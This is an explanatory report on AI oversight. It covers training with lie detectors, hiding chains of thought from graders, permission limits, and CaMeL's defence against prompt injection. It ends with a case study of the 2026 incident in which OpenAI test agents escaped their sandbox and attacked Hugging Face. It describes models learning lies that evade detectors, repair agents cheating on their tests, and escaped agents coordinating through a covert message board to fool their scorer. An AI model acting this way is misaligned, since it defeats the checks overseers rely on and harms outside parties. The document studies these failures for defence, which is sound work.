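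The researchers set aside 5 per cent of the examples to train a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations. They then used it to decide who would label the remaining answers. Flagged answers went to an expensive reviewer who could recognise lies, and the rest went to a cheap reviewer who preferred undetected lies to truthful answers. Both reviewers were simulated with a fixed rule that scored a truthful answer 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1.

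The reviewers also made some random errors. They preferred an answer with score *A* to one with score *B* with probability

e^*A* / (e^*A* + e^*B*).

An undetected lie therefore beat the truth about 73 per cent of the time, and a detected lie about 12 per cent. If the detector caught a share *t* of lies, the lie won in a share

0.73(1 − *t*) + 0.12*t*

of all comparisons. Truth wins more often than not once *t* exceeds about 0.38, so a developer might expect a detector that catches half of all lies to be good enough.

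That depends on how the model learns from the labels. Cundy and Gleave compared two methods. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from the fixed pairs. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those a reward model scores highest. In the table below, the third column is calculated with the formula above, and the last gives the share of lies among the trained models' answers to 100 prompts.

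| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Comparisons in which the lie won | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95 per cent | 15 per cent | 8 per cent |
| GRPO | 57 per cent | 38 per cent | 93 per cent |
| DPO | 82 per cent | 23 per cent | 15 per cent |

The second row is the most worrying. The reviewers preferred the truth in most comparisons, yet the model learned to lie almost every time, because GRPO let it try out answers and find the kinds of lies the detector missed. DPO trained the model on only one lie per question and gave it no feedback on lies of its own. The lying rate under DPO rose gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates. Under GRPO, it jumped to more than 85 per cent once the detector caught fewer than about three-quarters of lies.

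Deception also depended on the KL penalty, which limits how far training can move the model. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left roughly 90 per cent of answers as undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90 per cent, the penalty made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave suggest this was because the reward model had too few examples of successful lies to learn from. When they used a more accurate reward model with GRPO, deception generally increased, because such a model also learns more precisely which lies reviewers accept.

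The GRPO model only partly evaded the detector. Many of its lies scored below the detector's threshold but well above typical truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. Another language model gave the final verdicts, and it agreed with human labels 91 per cent of the time. Its errors could account for some of the 8 per cent in the first row, but they can't explain the gap between 8 and 93 per cent.

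Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90 per cent of lies on relevant material, training on fixed pairs, using a KL penalty to keep the model close to an honest starting point, and holding back additional monitoring to check for evasion. Their experiments used a single dataset and started with models that developers had already trained to be honest. They also doubt that developers of the largest models can keep the KL penalty this strong, because recent methods for training reasoning models use increasingly weak ones.

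### Why larger models told fewer undetected lies

A larger model might be better at exploiting a detector's weaknesses, but its activations might also make lies easier to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues, also at FAR AI, measured the combined effect on five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six smaller Qwen models. With a fixed β, some models move further from their starting point than others, so they adjusted β during training to make the final distances about equal.

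When the detector caught 99 per cent of lies during labelling, undetected lies made up 34 per cent of answers from the smallest Llama model and 14 per cent from the largest. This decline with model size was robust only when the detector caught at least 80 per cent of lies. The result is encouraging for preference training, but 14 per cent is still about one answer in seven, and that figure comes from few experiments.

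Some of the remaining lies probably came from the labels. Even with 99 per cent detection, the simulated reviewers preferred the lie in about one comparison in eight, mostly because the expensive reviewer sometimes chose a lie that the detector had caught. The first stage of training teaches the model to imitate the preferred answers, so it learned from those lies before reinforcement learning began. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the model's deceptiveness after this stage and the reward model's preference for undetected lies each contributed to how deceptive the final model was. Larger models had reward models that learned the cheap reviewer's preferences better, but they were also more honest after the first stage, which helped to offset this.

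The researchers also tried a cheaper method that gives every flagged answer a low score instead of sending it to an expensive reviewer. When the detector caught at least 90 per cent of lies, roughly 10 to 20 per cent of answers were undetected lies with either method. The cheaper method also gives low scores to honest answers flagged by mistake, but there were few of these when the detector had learned from the same kind of material.

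False alarms became a serious problem when it had learned from something else. Hollinsworth and colleagues give these rates for detectors set to catch 90 per cent of lies:

| Material used to train the detector | Honest Llama answers flagged | Honest Qwen answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.3 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| Other datasets | 3.7 to 14 per cent | 43 to 67 per cent |

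Out of a million honest Llama answers, the first detector would send about 3,000 to the expensive reviewer, and the other detectors would each send between 37,000 and 140,000. For Qwen, the reviewer would have to read about half of all answers. Differences in writing style alone could also make a detector flag many honest answers. At high detection rates, a detector trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of the truthful answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

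Lies were also unusually easy to define in these experiments. Each one contradicted something in the conversation, so a monitor reading only the text could have spotted it. *The Deception Problem* (2026), a bulletin about FAR AI's other work, warns that models trained with lie detectors can learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. In the labelling experiments, the detector influenced training only through the labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite another 2026 study that penalised models directly based on a detector's verdicts. Direct penalties can also lead to evasion, but a strong enough KL penalty or a suitable weight on the detector's verdict prevented it.

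### Repair against several tests at once

Developers can also train against several tests and keep others back. Chen and colleagues had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 do this for ten known alignment failures in small, openly available models, including flattery, deception, prompt injection and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, then shared the result and tried again.

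Each failure had three to five tests that the agents tried to improve on, without seeing the test questions. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which drops sharply if a method helps on one test but hardly at all on another. If a method closes 64 per cent of the gap on one test and 4 per cent on a second, the ordinary average is 34 per cent, but the geometric mean is √(0.64 × 0.04), or 16 per cent. A method that makes no progress on even one test scores zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

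The researchers kept one further test for each failure hidden from the agents. On all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved on the hidden test. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and to almost all the conversations that the auditing tool Petri used to probe for the same failures. This is good evidence that training changed the behaviour in more situations than the ones it targeted. When the agents worked against only one test, the improvement did not carry over. A company that trains its agent against one monitor should therefore expect less from the result than one that trains against several different measures of the same harm.

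In an experiment closer to the work of an AI company, Chen and colleagues also had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used roughly 2,400 examples and scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. To guard against false improvements, the search excluded any solution that made one of the ten failures significantly worse or made the model better at noticing tests. But the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65 per cent is weaker evidence than the results from the smaller models, where Petri was not used to choose the method.

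Human researchers did less well than the agents, though the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, and the agents overtook the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not improve it after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150.

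The agents also cheated while repairing other models. A monitor that read records of their work, including their reasoning, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would improve its score. In others, agents built training data that imitated a test, or they tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best for a failure came from these attempts. They caution that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

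All ten failures already had public tests, so each was already known and measurable. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they measured only a few of the abilities that training could have damaged. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on harder problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor the agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that they have aligned the next system. The argument applies even to agents that are not trying to sabotage the work.

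The company's problem is now closer to the easy end of this range. Its staff know what a harmful deletion looks like and can count missing records, so they could write several tests and keep one out of training.

### Keeping some detectors out of training

A developer who trains against every available detector has no independent way to check the result. The usual precaution is to train against some detectors and keep others only for testing and monitoring. Many researchers put a model's chain of thought in the second group, because training can easily change what the model writes there.

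For this reason OpenAI tries not to show its models' chains of thought (CoT) to the graders that score the models, and it has built an automated system that has found some breaches of this rule. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes training in which graders had access to the CoT. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft of OpenAI's account. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of practice runs.

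OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had little effect. Seeing the reasoning did not measurably change the graders' scores, and OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can read the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought. Nearly all of them involved more affected samples than the released models had, and the measured properties of the reasoning still did not change substantially.

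Redwood Research mostly agreed. The reviewer thought the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused, but pointed out that a rare and important effect could escape these checks. Suppose a model mentioned a worrying goal in one of every thousand affected runs, and graders penalised it only in those runs. In 10 million practice runs, 150,000 would be affected and the model would be penalised in 150. That might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, while hardly changing an average over all its reasoning. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such statements at around 3 per cent.

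Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward function in about 8 per cent of training episodes, and that the same error affected two earlier models. A separate error exposed Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training.

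Simple checks can find the larger kind of error. If 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, a person who inspects 100 at random has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If 0.01 per cent are faulty, the chance is about 1 per cent. Redwood Research also suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of runs and checking whether the score changes. It estimates that a process to prevent such errors would have taken one person a couple of weeks. Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its safety case for Mythos, so the mistake did less damage than it would have at a company whose main safeguard was a reasoning monitor.

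Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. Training on a model's final answers can also alter its reasoning, and a new model may imitate an older one whose reasoning was already unreliable. According to the review of OpenAI's mistake, both very plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, however, reinforcement learning at the scale then used did not appear to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor.

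A detector can also affect training without anyone deciding to use it as a reward. Cundy and Gleave note that giving human reviewers a lie alarm amounts to putting the detector into training, because the alarm changes which answers the reviewers prefer. Discarding models that fail a check can have a weaker version of the same effect. Suppose each training run has a 20 per cent chance of producing an honest model, a 70 per cent chance of producing one whose misbehaviour the detector catches and a 10 per cent chance of producing one whose misbehaviour it misses. If the developers retrain from scratch until a model passes, the chance that the model has hidden misbehaviour is 10/(20 + 10), or one in three. Chen and colleagues allowed for this with the small models. They used the hidden test to choose which method to examine further, then relied on Petri, which had not influenced the choice.

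Test scenarios can lose their value in a similar way. Redwood Research warns that training a model on situations designed to tempt it into misbehaving, or on similar examples, may teach it to recognise tests. Developers therefore need to measure evaluation awareness before and after such training.

The drawback of this precaution is that developers may know about a fault and still decline to train against the evidence that revealed it. If the company's agent writes that it will delete real customers to lower the count, penalising that sentence is the quickest way to remove it, but the deletions might continue. The company would do better to change the scoring rule so that a missing record is penalised as heavily as a blank field, retrain the agent under the new rule, and use its reasoning to check whether the plan has gone. This works because the harm also shows up in the database. Some faults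 appear only in the reasoning, such as a hidden goal that has not yet affected anything the agent does. The developers must then either leave the fault uncorrected for a while or train against the reasoning and lose some of their ability to tell whether the correction worked.

They may be able to avoid that choice for faults that have already caused harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, during which staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and improved the model's alignment. Before restoring limited access, it also added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control, so it did not rely on retraining alone.

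## Limiting what an AI system is able to do

A company that cannot tell whether retraining has worked can still limit the damage the agent can do. If the agent's database account lets it read and edit records but not delete them, every deletion command fails, whether it comes from an attacker's text, a software bug or a learned habit. Nobody has to inspect the command or recognise it as harmful, so this protection doesn't depend on the inspection rate, *q*, or the recognition rate, *r*.

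But the agent can still edit the database. If its reward function penalises missing fields, it may learn to fill them with invented telephone numbers, which the database will store just as it stores real ones.

### Permissions, walls and second keys

Much of the thinking behind such restrictions dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for designing protection into computers. The best known is least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle is useful even when there is no attacker.

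They also recommended denying access unless a rule grants it, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission the agent needs, the agent's work stops and somebody complains. If she instead lists forbidden actions and leaves one out, everything runs normally and the gap may go unnoticed until the agent uses it.

Isolation restricts what a program can access. In Saltzer and Schroeder's simplest model, hardware checks every use of memory against the start and length of the program's own region. A program whose region starts at location 20,000 and runs for 5,000 locations cannot read location 30,000, whatever its instructions are. A sandbox for an AI agent applies the same idea to files and network connections.

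Another principle, separation of privilege, requires two keys, as a bank does for a safe-deposit box. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. For example, a company can let an agent write a change to its software but allow only a member of staff to release it.

Human approval is a similar safeguard, and it makes most sense for irreversible actions. Saltzer and Schroeder use "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement. Approval therefore again depends on someone recognising harm, and a second approver helps only by recognising harm that the first one missed.

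### A coding agent with one project

Suppose the company also uses a coding agent to maintain the web form customers use to update their details. The agent can read and write only that project's files and run its tests in a sandbox. It has no password for the customer database and cannot release the code it writes.

| What the agent attempts | Result | Does anyone have to recognise the harm? |
|---|---|---|
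| Delete the company database | Fails | No |
| Change another team's code | Fails | No |
| Release new code to the live website | Waits for approval | Yes, the approver |
| Write a subtle flaw into the form | Succeeds | Yes, a reviewer or the author of a test |

The flaw might be that the agent's code finds a customer's record by surname and postcode instead of account number. No two customers in the test data share both, so every test passes and the reviewer approves the code. Some weeks later, a woman who lives with her father and shares his surname updates her details, and the form overwrites his record.

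Every step was within somebody's permissions. The agent could write to the project, the reviewer could release the code, and the live form had permission to edit customer records because that is its purpose. The agent damaged a database it could not access itself, through a program that had more permissions than it did. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, a commentary from September 2026, argues that a security boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. For a coding agent, that includes every system that will ever run its code.

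The permissions also apply equally to an honest mistake and a shortcut that training rewarded. This is an advantage when they prevent the harm, because nobody has to establish the cause. It doesn't help with the flawed form, because the permissions allow both kinds of mistake.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows what one large class of security mechanisms can achieve. These mechanisms, which include firewalls and most of the protections in operating systems, monitor a program's steps as it runs and stop it if the next step would break a policy. They have no information about the program's future steps, or about what it would have done in some other run.

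Write σ for a run of the program, which may go on for ever, and σ[..*i*] for its first *i* steps. A policy divides runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It is a *safety property* if every unacceptable run σ has some step *i* for which

σ[..*i*] followed by τ is unacceptable, for every possible continuation τ.

Any violation of a safety property can be seen within a finite stretch of behaviour, and nothing that happens later can undo it. "Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, and a safety property can concern something trivial.

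Schneider's example is a policy that forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. If the program reads a file, does a calculation and then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it at the third step.

Schneider proved that if a policy is not a safety property, no mechanism in this class can enforce it exactly. Access control is a safety property, because a violation ends with an attempt at a forbidden operation. A guarantee that nobody will wait forever to use a resource is not a safety property, because however long someone has waited, access might still come at the next step. Adding a deadline makes it one. Similarly, a monitor can never catch the company's agent breaking the rule "repair every incomplete record eventually". If the rule sets a 24-hour deadline, the monitor can detect when the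 agent misses it, but can't repair the record itself.

Information flow fails for another reason. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. Sandbagging seems to have the same structure, since it depends on what else the model could have done.

Engineers can often work around the theorem by enforcing a stricter policy than the one they want. For instance, a monitor could prevent leaks by blocking all messages, including harmless ones. At the extreme, a monitor that never lets the program start would enforce every safety property.

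### Why "do not give subtly bad advice" is not yet a rule

Schneider's monitor needs a test that a program can compute from the steps it observes. For an assistant that advises small businesses on tax, the policy "do not give subtly bad advice" may look like a safety property because the assistant gives each piece of advice at a definite moment, but the observed steps may not settle whether the advice is bad. Advice to delay a payment could be sensible for a firm that expects a refund and ruinous for one that is about to lose its overdraft. If neither firm mentioned these facts, the two conversations could be identical word for word, and a monitor with access only to the conversation must then allow both or stop both.

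Somebody could replace the policy with an observable rule, such as "do not recommend delaying a payment before stating the penalty for late payment". This is a safety property, because the violation happens at the moment of the recommendation. Enforcing it is still difficult. Schneider notes that even the simple rule about messages works only if its author has identified every way of sending one, including some "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. There are far more ways to recommend a delay in English than to send a message through an operating system.

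Even if the rule were perfectly enforced, the assistant could state the penalty and then give bad advice about the delay or anything else. The rule is a proxy for good advice, much as a reward function is a proxy for good work, and its author can cover only the kinds of bad advice she has thought of. Requiring the company's form to look up customers by account number alone would likewise have saved the father's record, but only if someone had foreseen the problem.

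A language model used as the monitor could recognise a recommendation in many different wordings, but it wouldn't have the missing facts about the client. Analysing a program before it runs avoids the restriction to observed behaviour. In one method Schneider describes, a program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys a policy, and a computer checks the proof. But somebody still has to write the policy precisely enough to prove that a program obeys it.

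### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a related difficulty. A customer wants to use a service program he does not trust, and has to give it confidential data. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from passing that data to anyone else.

Forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but Lampson called this rule "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system would break it. His more workable rule lets a confined program call another only if the customer trusts the second program or confines it too. Information can still escape through system features that nobody designed for communication, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find all of them in even a moderately complex system. A customer who could tolerate some leakage might do better to limit how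 much escapes.

Lampson set aside another danger at the start of his note, that a service "may not perform as advertised" even when the customer has prevented all unauthorised access. He saw no general technical solution apart from certifying the program. This worried him less than leakage because incorrect outputs would give the customer evidence of the problem, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

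That reassurance depends on whether the customer can tell when an output is wrong. A payroll program that pays someone twice leaves obvious evidence, but the flawed web form leaves none until two customers share a surname and postcode, and even then the father may not notice for years.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL is a more recent design that defends an AI agent against prompt injection by restricting what the agent can do. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2025, building on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2025) explains how CaMeL works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

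CaMeL divides the agent's work between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the emails or web pages that an attacker might have written. It turns the request into a short program. A quarantined model extracts information from the outside text but cannot use tools. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of policies before each use of a tool.

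Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the message. If the email also contains an order to forward her whole mailbox, the order has no effect because the program has no forwarding step. The email might still give a false address for Bob, but the interpreter records that the address came from untrusted text, so a policy can require the user's approval before the agent writes to an unfamiliar address.

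According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL guarantees that an agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it cannot add a new one. Policies govern what data may go into each call. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee does not automatically hold for a group of agents that each use CaMeL, and they designed an extension to restore it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, identify some gaps in how CaMeL tracks data and note that it lacks a formal proof like the one they give for their own design.

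Other researchers have re-run CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks, such as banking and booking travel, and plants hostile instructions in what they read. These results come from *SecureClaw* (2026), *AgentSys* (2026) and Garby and colleagues:

| Re-run | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9 per cent) |
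| *AgentSys*, using GPT-4o-mini | 0 per cent | 29.97 per cent |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, policy checks on | None | 18 of 48 (37.5 per cent) |

All three works present a design that competes with CaMeL, and the first adapted CaMeL's published code to fit its tests, so these figures are not a neutral comparison. SecureClaw itself completed 59 of the 97 tasks. Garby and colleagues' re-run is the most informative because it separates the effects of CaMeL's two parts. CaMeL completed about twice as many banking tasks with the policy checks off as with them on, but some attacks succeeded when they were off.

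### A faithful plan can be a bad one

Garby and colleagues' own agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent did what the user asked, and to refuse, it would have had to judge the request suspicious, which tracking the origin of data cannot do. CaMeL's original evaluation included a failure on the same task, and Garby and colleagues regard such cases as the "semantic limit" of this kind of defence.

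The limit is more serious when the harmful behaviour comes from the model itself. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the user's initial request among the design's gaps, and CaMeL also relies on the privileged model to turn that request into a sensible plan. Suppose this model has learned that deleting incomplete records scores well, and an employee asks it to tidy the database. The model can include the deletions in its plan. Because no outsider has influenced the plan, the guarantee still holds, and the interpreter carries out every deletion.

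A policy that forbids deletions would stop this plan, regardless of who or what was responsible for it. Garby and colleagues similarly say that, in their design, even a fully compromised model has no authority beyond the trusted tools and their checks, unless its plan uses a built-in override that declares untrusted data acceptable. So the policies offer some protection against a misaligned model, while the fixed plan mainly protects the user's instruction from outsiders. Neither would have detected a problem with a web form that looks people up by surname.

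### Authority and visibility

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. Sancho, a threat researcher at the security company TrendAI, thinks the agents simply pursued the objectives they had been given. *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* (Sancho, 2026) argues that the main security question is now what authority a system has, rather than how intelligent it is. An agent chooses its own route to an objective and interprets the objective differently in different contexts, so developers need reliable limits on what it can reach. Sancho recommends least privilege, divided networks and several layers of defence, which security teams already use for people and ordinary software.

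Tests at the UK AI Security Institute support him. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. They did not have to escape from a sandbox, because their access allowed more than their testers meant to authorise. Narrower access would probably have prevented most of these actions without anyone having to explain why the agents took them.

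Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Verma (2026) makes a different argument in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*. She notes that AI laboratories quickly tightened restrictions after the summer's incidents, but argues that containment and control both depend on detection, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do.

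This claim is too strong in general, since the database rejects a deletion command whether or not anyone is watching. But it is right about limits that fail silently and about harm done within a system's permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly warned in 1975 that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms could produce false confidence in the system as a whole. Sancho doesn't really disagree, because he also wants companies to monitor agents and be able to interrupt them quickly.

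Many limits only give people time to notice a problem. Suppose the company lets its agent move records to an archive, which another program empties after 30 days. If staff have a 5 per cent chance each day of noticing that a record is wrongly missing, they have about a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of noticing in time. If they cannot recognise the removal as wrong, the chance is zero, and the archive only delays the loss by a month.

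### The cost in usefulness

Every restriction rules out some useful work. Most of the 41 defences surveyed in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. An agent that has to settle its plan in advance is poorly suited to an instruction such as "deal with whatever this customer is asking for". A smaller drawback is that 33 of the defences need extra computation. In the AgentSys comparison, CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens, more than twice as many as either of two other designs that limit what an agent can do.

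*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes work by 11 researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, in exchange for better security.

More capable models may recover some of the tasks lost to these restrictions. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extension of CaMeL reduced task completion less as models improved, and the loss was modest for the strongest ones. But they ran it without security policies, and in Garby and colleagues' tests the policies halved CaMeL's completion rate even with models from 2026. Garby and colleagues also cite TypeGuard, a system that completed 15 of 21 workplace messaging tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Its designers observed that many of the tasks involve flows of information "that no secure policy would admit". A better model cannot recover those tasks,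 because completing them requires information flows that the policy forbids.

Asking a person to approve the difficult cases recovers some of the lost work, but the agent is no longer fully automatic. If it asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes a minute to check properly, the approver spends more than three hours on them. Willison warns that people who face constant requests may start saying yes to everything, so adding more approvals can make the approver less likely to notice a request that should be refused. It is better to reserve approval for the few actions that nobody can undo.

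The company's original restriction also has a drawback, because an agent that cannot delete anything cannot remove duplicates, which was part of its job. The company could let it delete a record only if another has the same account number, stop it from editing account numbers, and allow at most 50 deletions a day. A program can check all three conditions, and even if the agent misuses the permission for a week, it can remove no more than 350 records. But the program cannot determine whether the agent kept the copy with the customer's current address.

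## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a security failure and an alignment failure

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that this was a failure of alignment as much as of security. That may well be right, but developers also need to know which change would have prevented the harm, and they can learn part of the answer from the published reports.

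### The evaluation and the attack

OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the evaluation without some of the safeguards in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company did not intend to release.

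The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research who spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found they could exchange messages through an internal service that supplied software packages, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then joined the attack. Agents reached the internet through flaws in the same service, found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process users' datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

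Many of these agents had a task they could not complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. If ExploitGym's estimate is right, models must also have solved some tasks in unintended ways, because only 22 per cent of the tasks had never been solved.

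Accounts of the agents' motive differ. In July, Fortune (2026) described them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August reports also say that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes instead that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they had little need for an answer key. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check that they had used the intended flaw.

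OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The two accounts overlap more than this suggests. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts, although roughly 5 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of that model. METR did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but could not rule that out.

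### Who noticed what, and when

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July alert were unaware of the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
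| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | Another alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI began to stop ExploitGym runs |
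| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | It linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face had locked the agents out eight days earlier, so OpenAI's discovery came too late to protect Hugging Face. The agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July.

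According to OpenAI's timeline, automated alerts prompted its investigations on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. This contradicts The Next Web's claim that manual audits and outside researchers found the breakouts at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that automated detection never did. The first alert came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems but did not prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more accurately describes the problem as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them.

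The formula for detection, inspection rate times recognition rate, leaves out the second of those failures. Let *s* be the share of recognised cases in which somebody stops the system. Then

share of harmful cases stopped = *q* × *r* × *s*.

On 27 June, staff examined the activity and correctly traced it to agents using a message board, but they saw no need to stop the run. If a company recognises 90 per cent of harmful cases but acts on only one in ten of those, it stops 9 per cent of harmful cases, and a monitor that recognised every case would raise that only to 10 per cent.

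### Changing one layer at a time

Improving one layer of protection, with everything else unchanged, might have prevented the break-in, exposed it sooner, or only moved it somewhere else. Nobody has tested how such a change would have affected the incident, so the middle column below is inference throughout. The right-hand column gives information from the reports.

| Change | Likely effect | Main evidence |
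|---|---|---|
| Repair known flaws in the shared service | Moved it | Agents got out again soon after the rebuild |
| Remove the shared service | Prevented this attack | It gave agents both their message board and their way to the internet |
| Narrow the agents' permissions | Delayed or moved it | The July message board needed only the access required to install software |
| Monitor reasoning live | Exposed it sooner | OpenAI's retrospective test |
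| Reward different behaviour in training | Made it less likely | Cheating had earned rewards |
| Give the agents different objectives | Prevented it, if nearly all of them had changed | Most agents on the board joined in |

The case for isolation rests on what happened when OpenAI tried repairs first. In early July, it blocked the flaw that agents had used, removed the exposed credentials and wiped the message board by rebuilding the service. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day agents had reached the internet through different flaws and set up a new board. After 20 July, OpenAI removed the service from its research environment. Removing it earlier would very probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, though tens of thousands of agents would still have been probing whatever remained. The cheating would also have continued inside the sandbox and distorted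 the test results.

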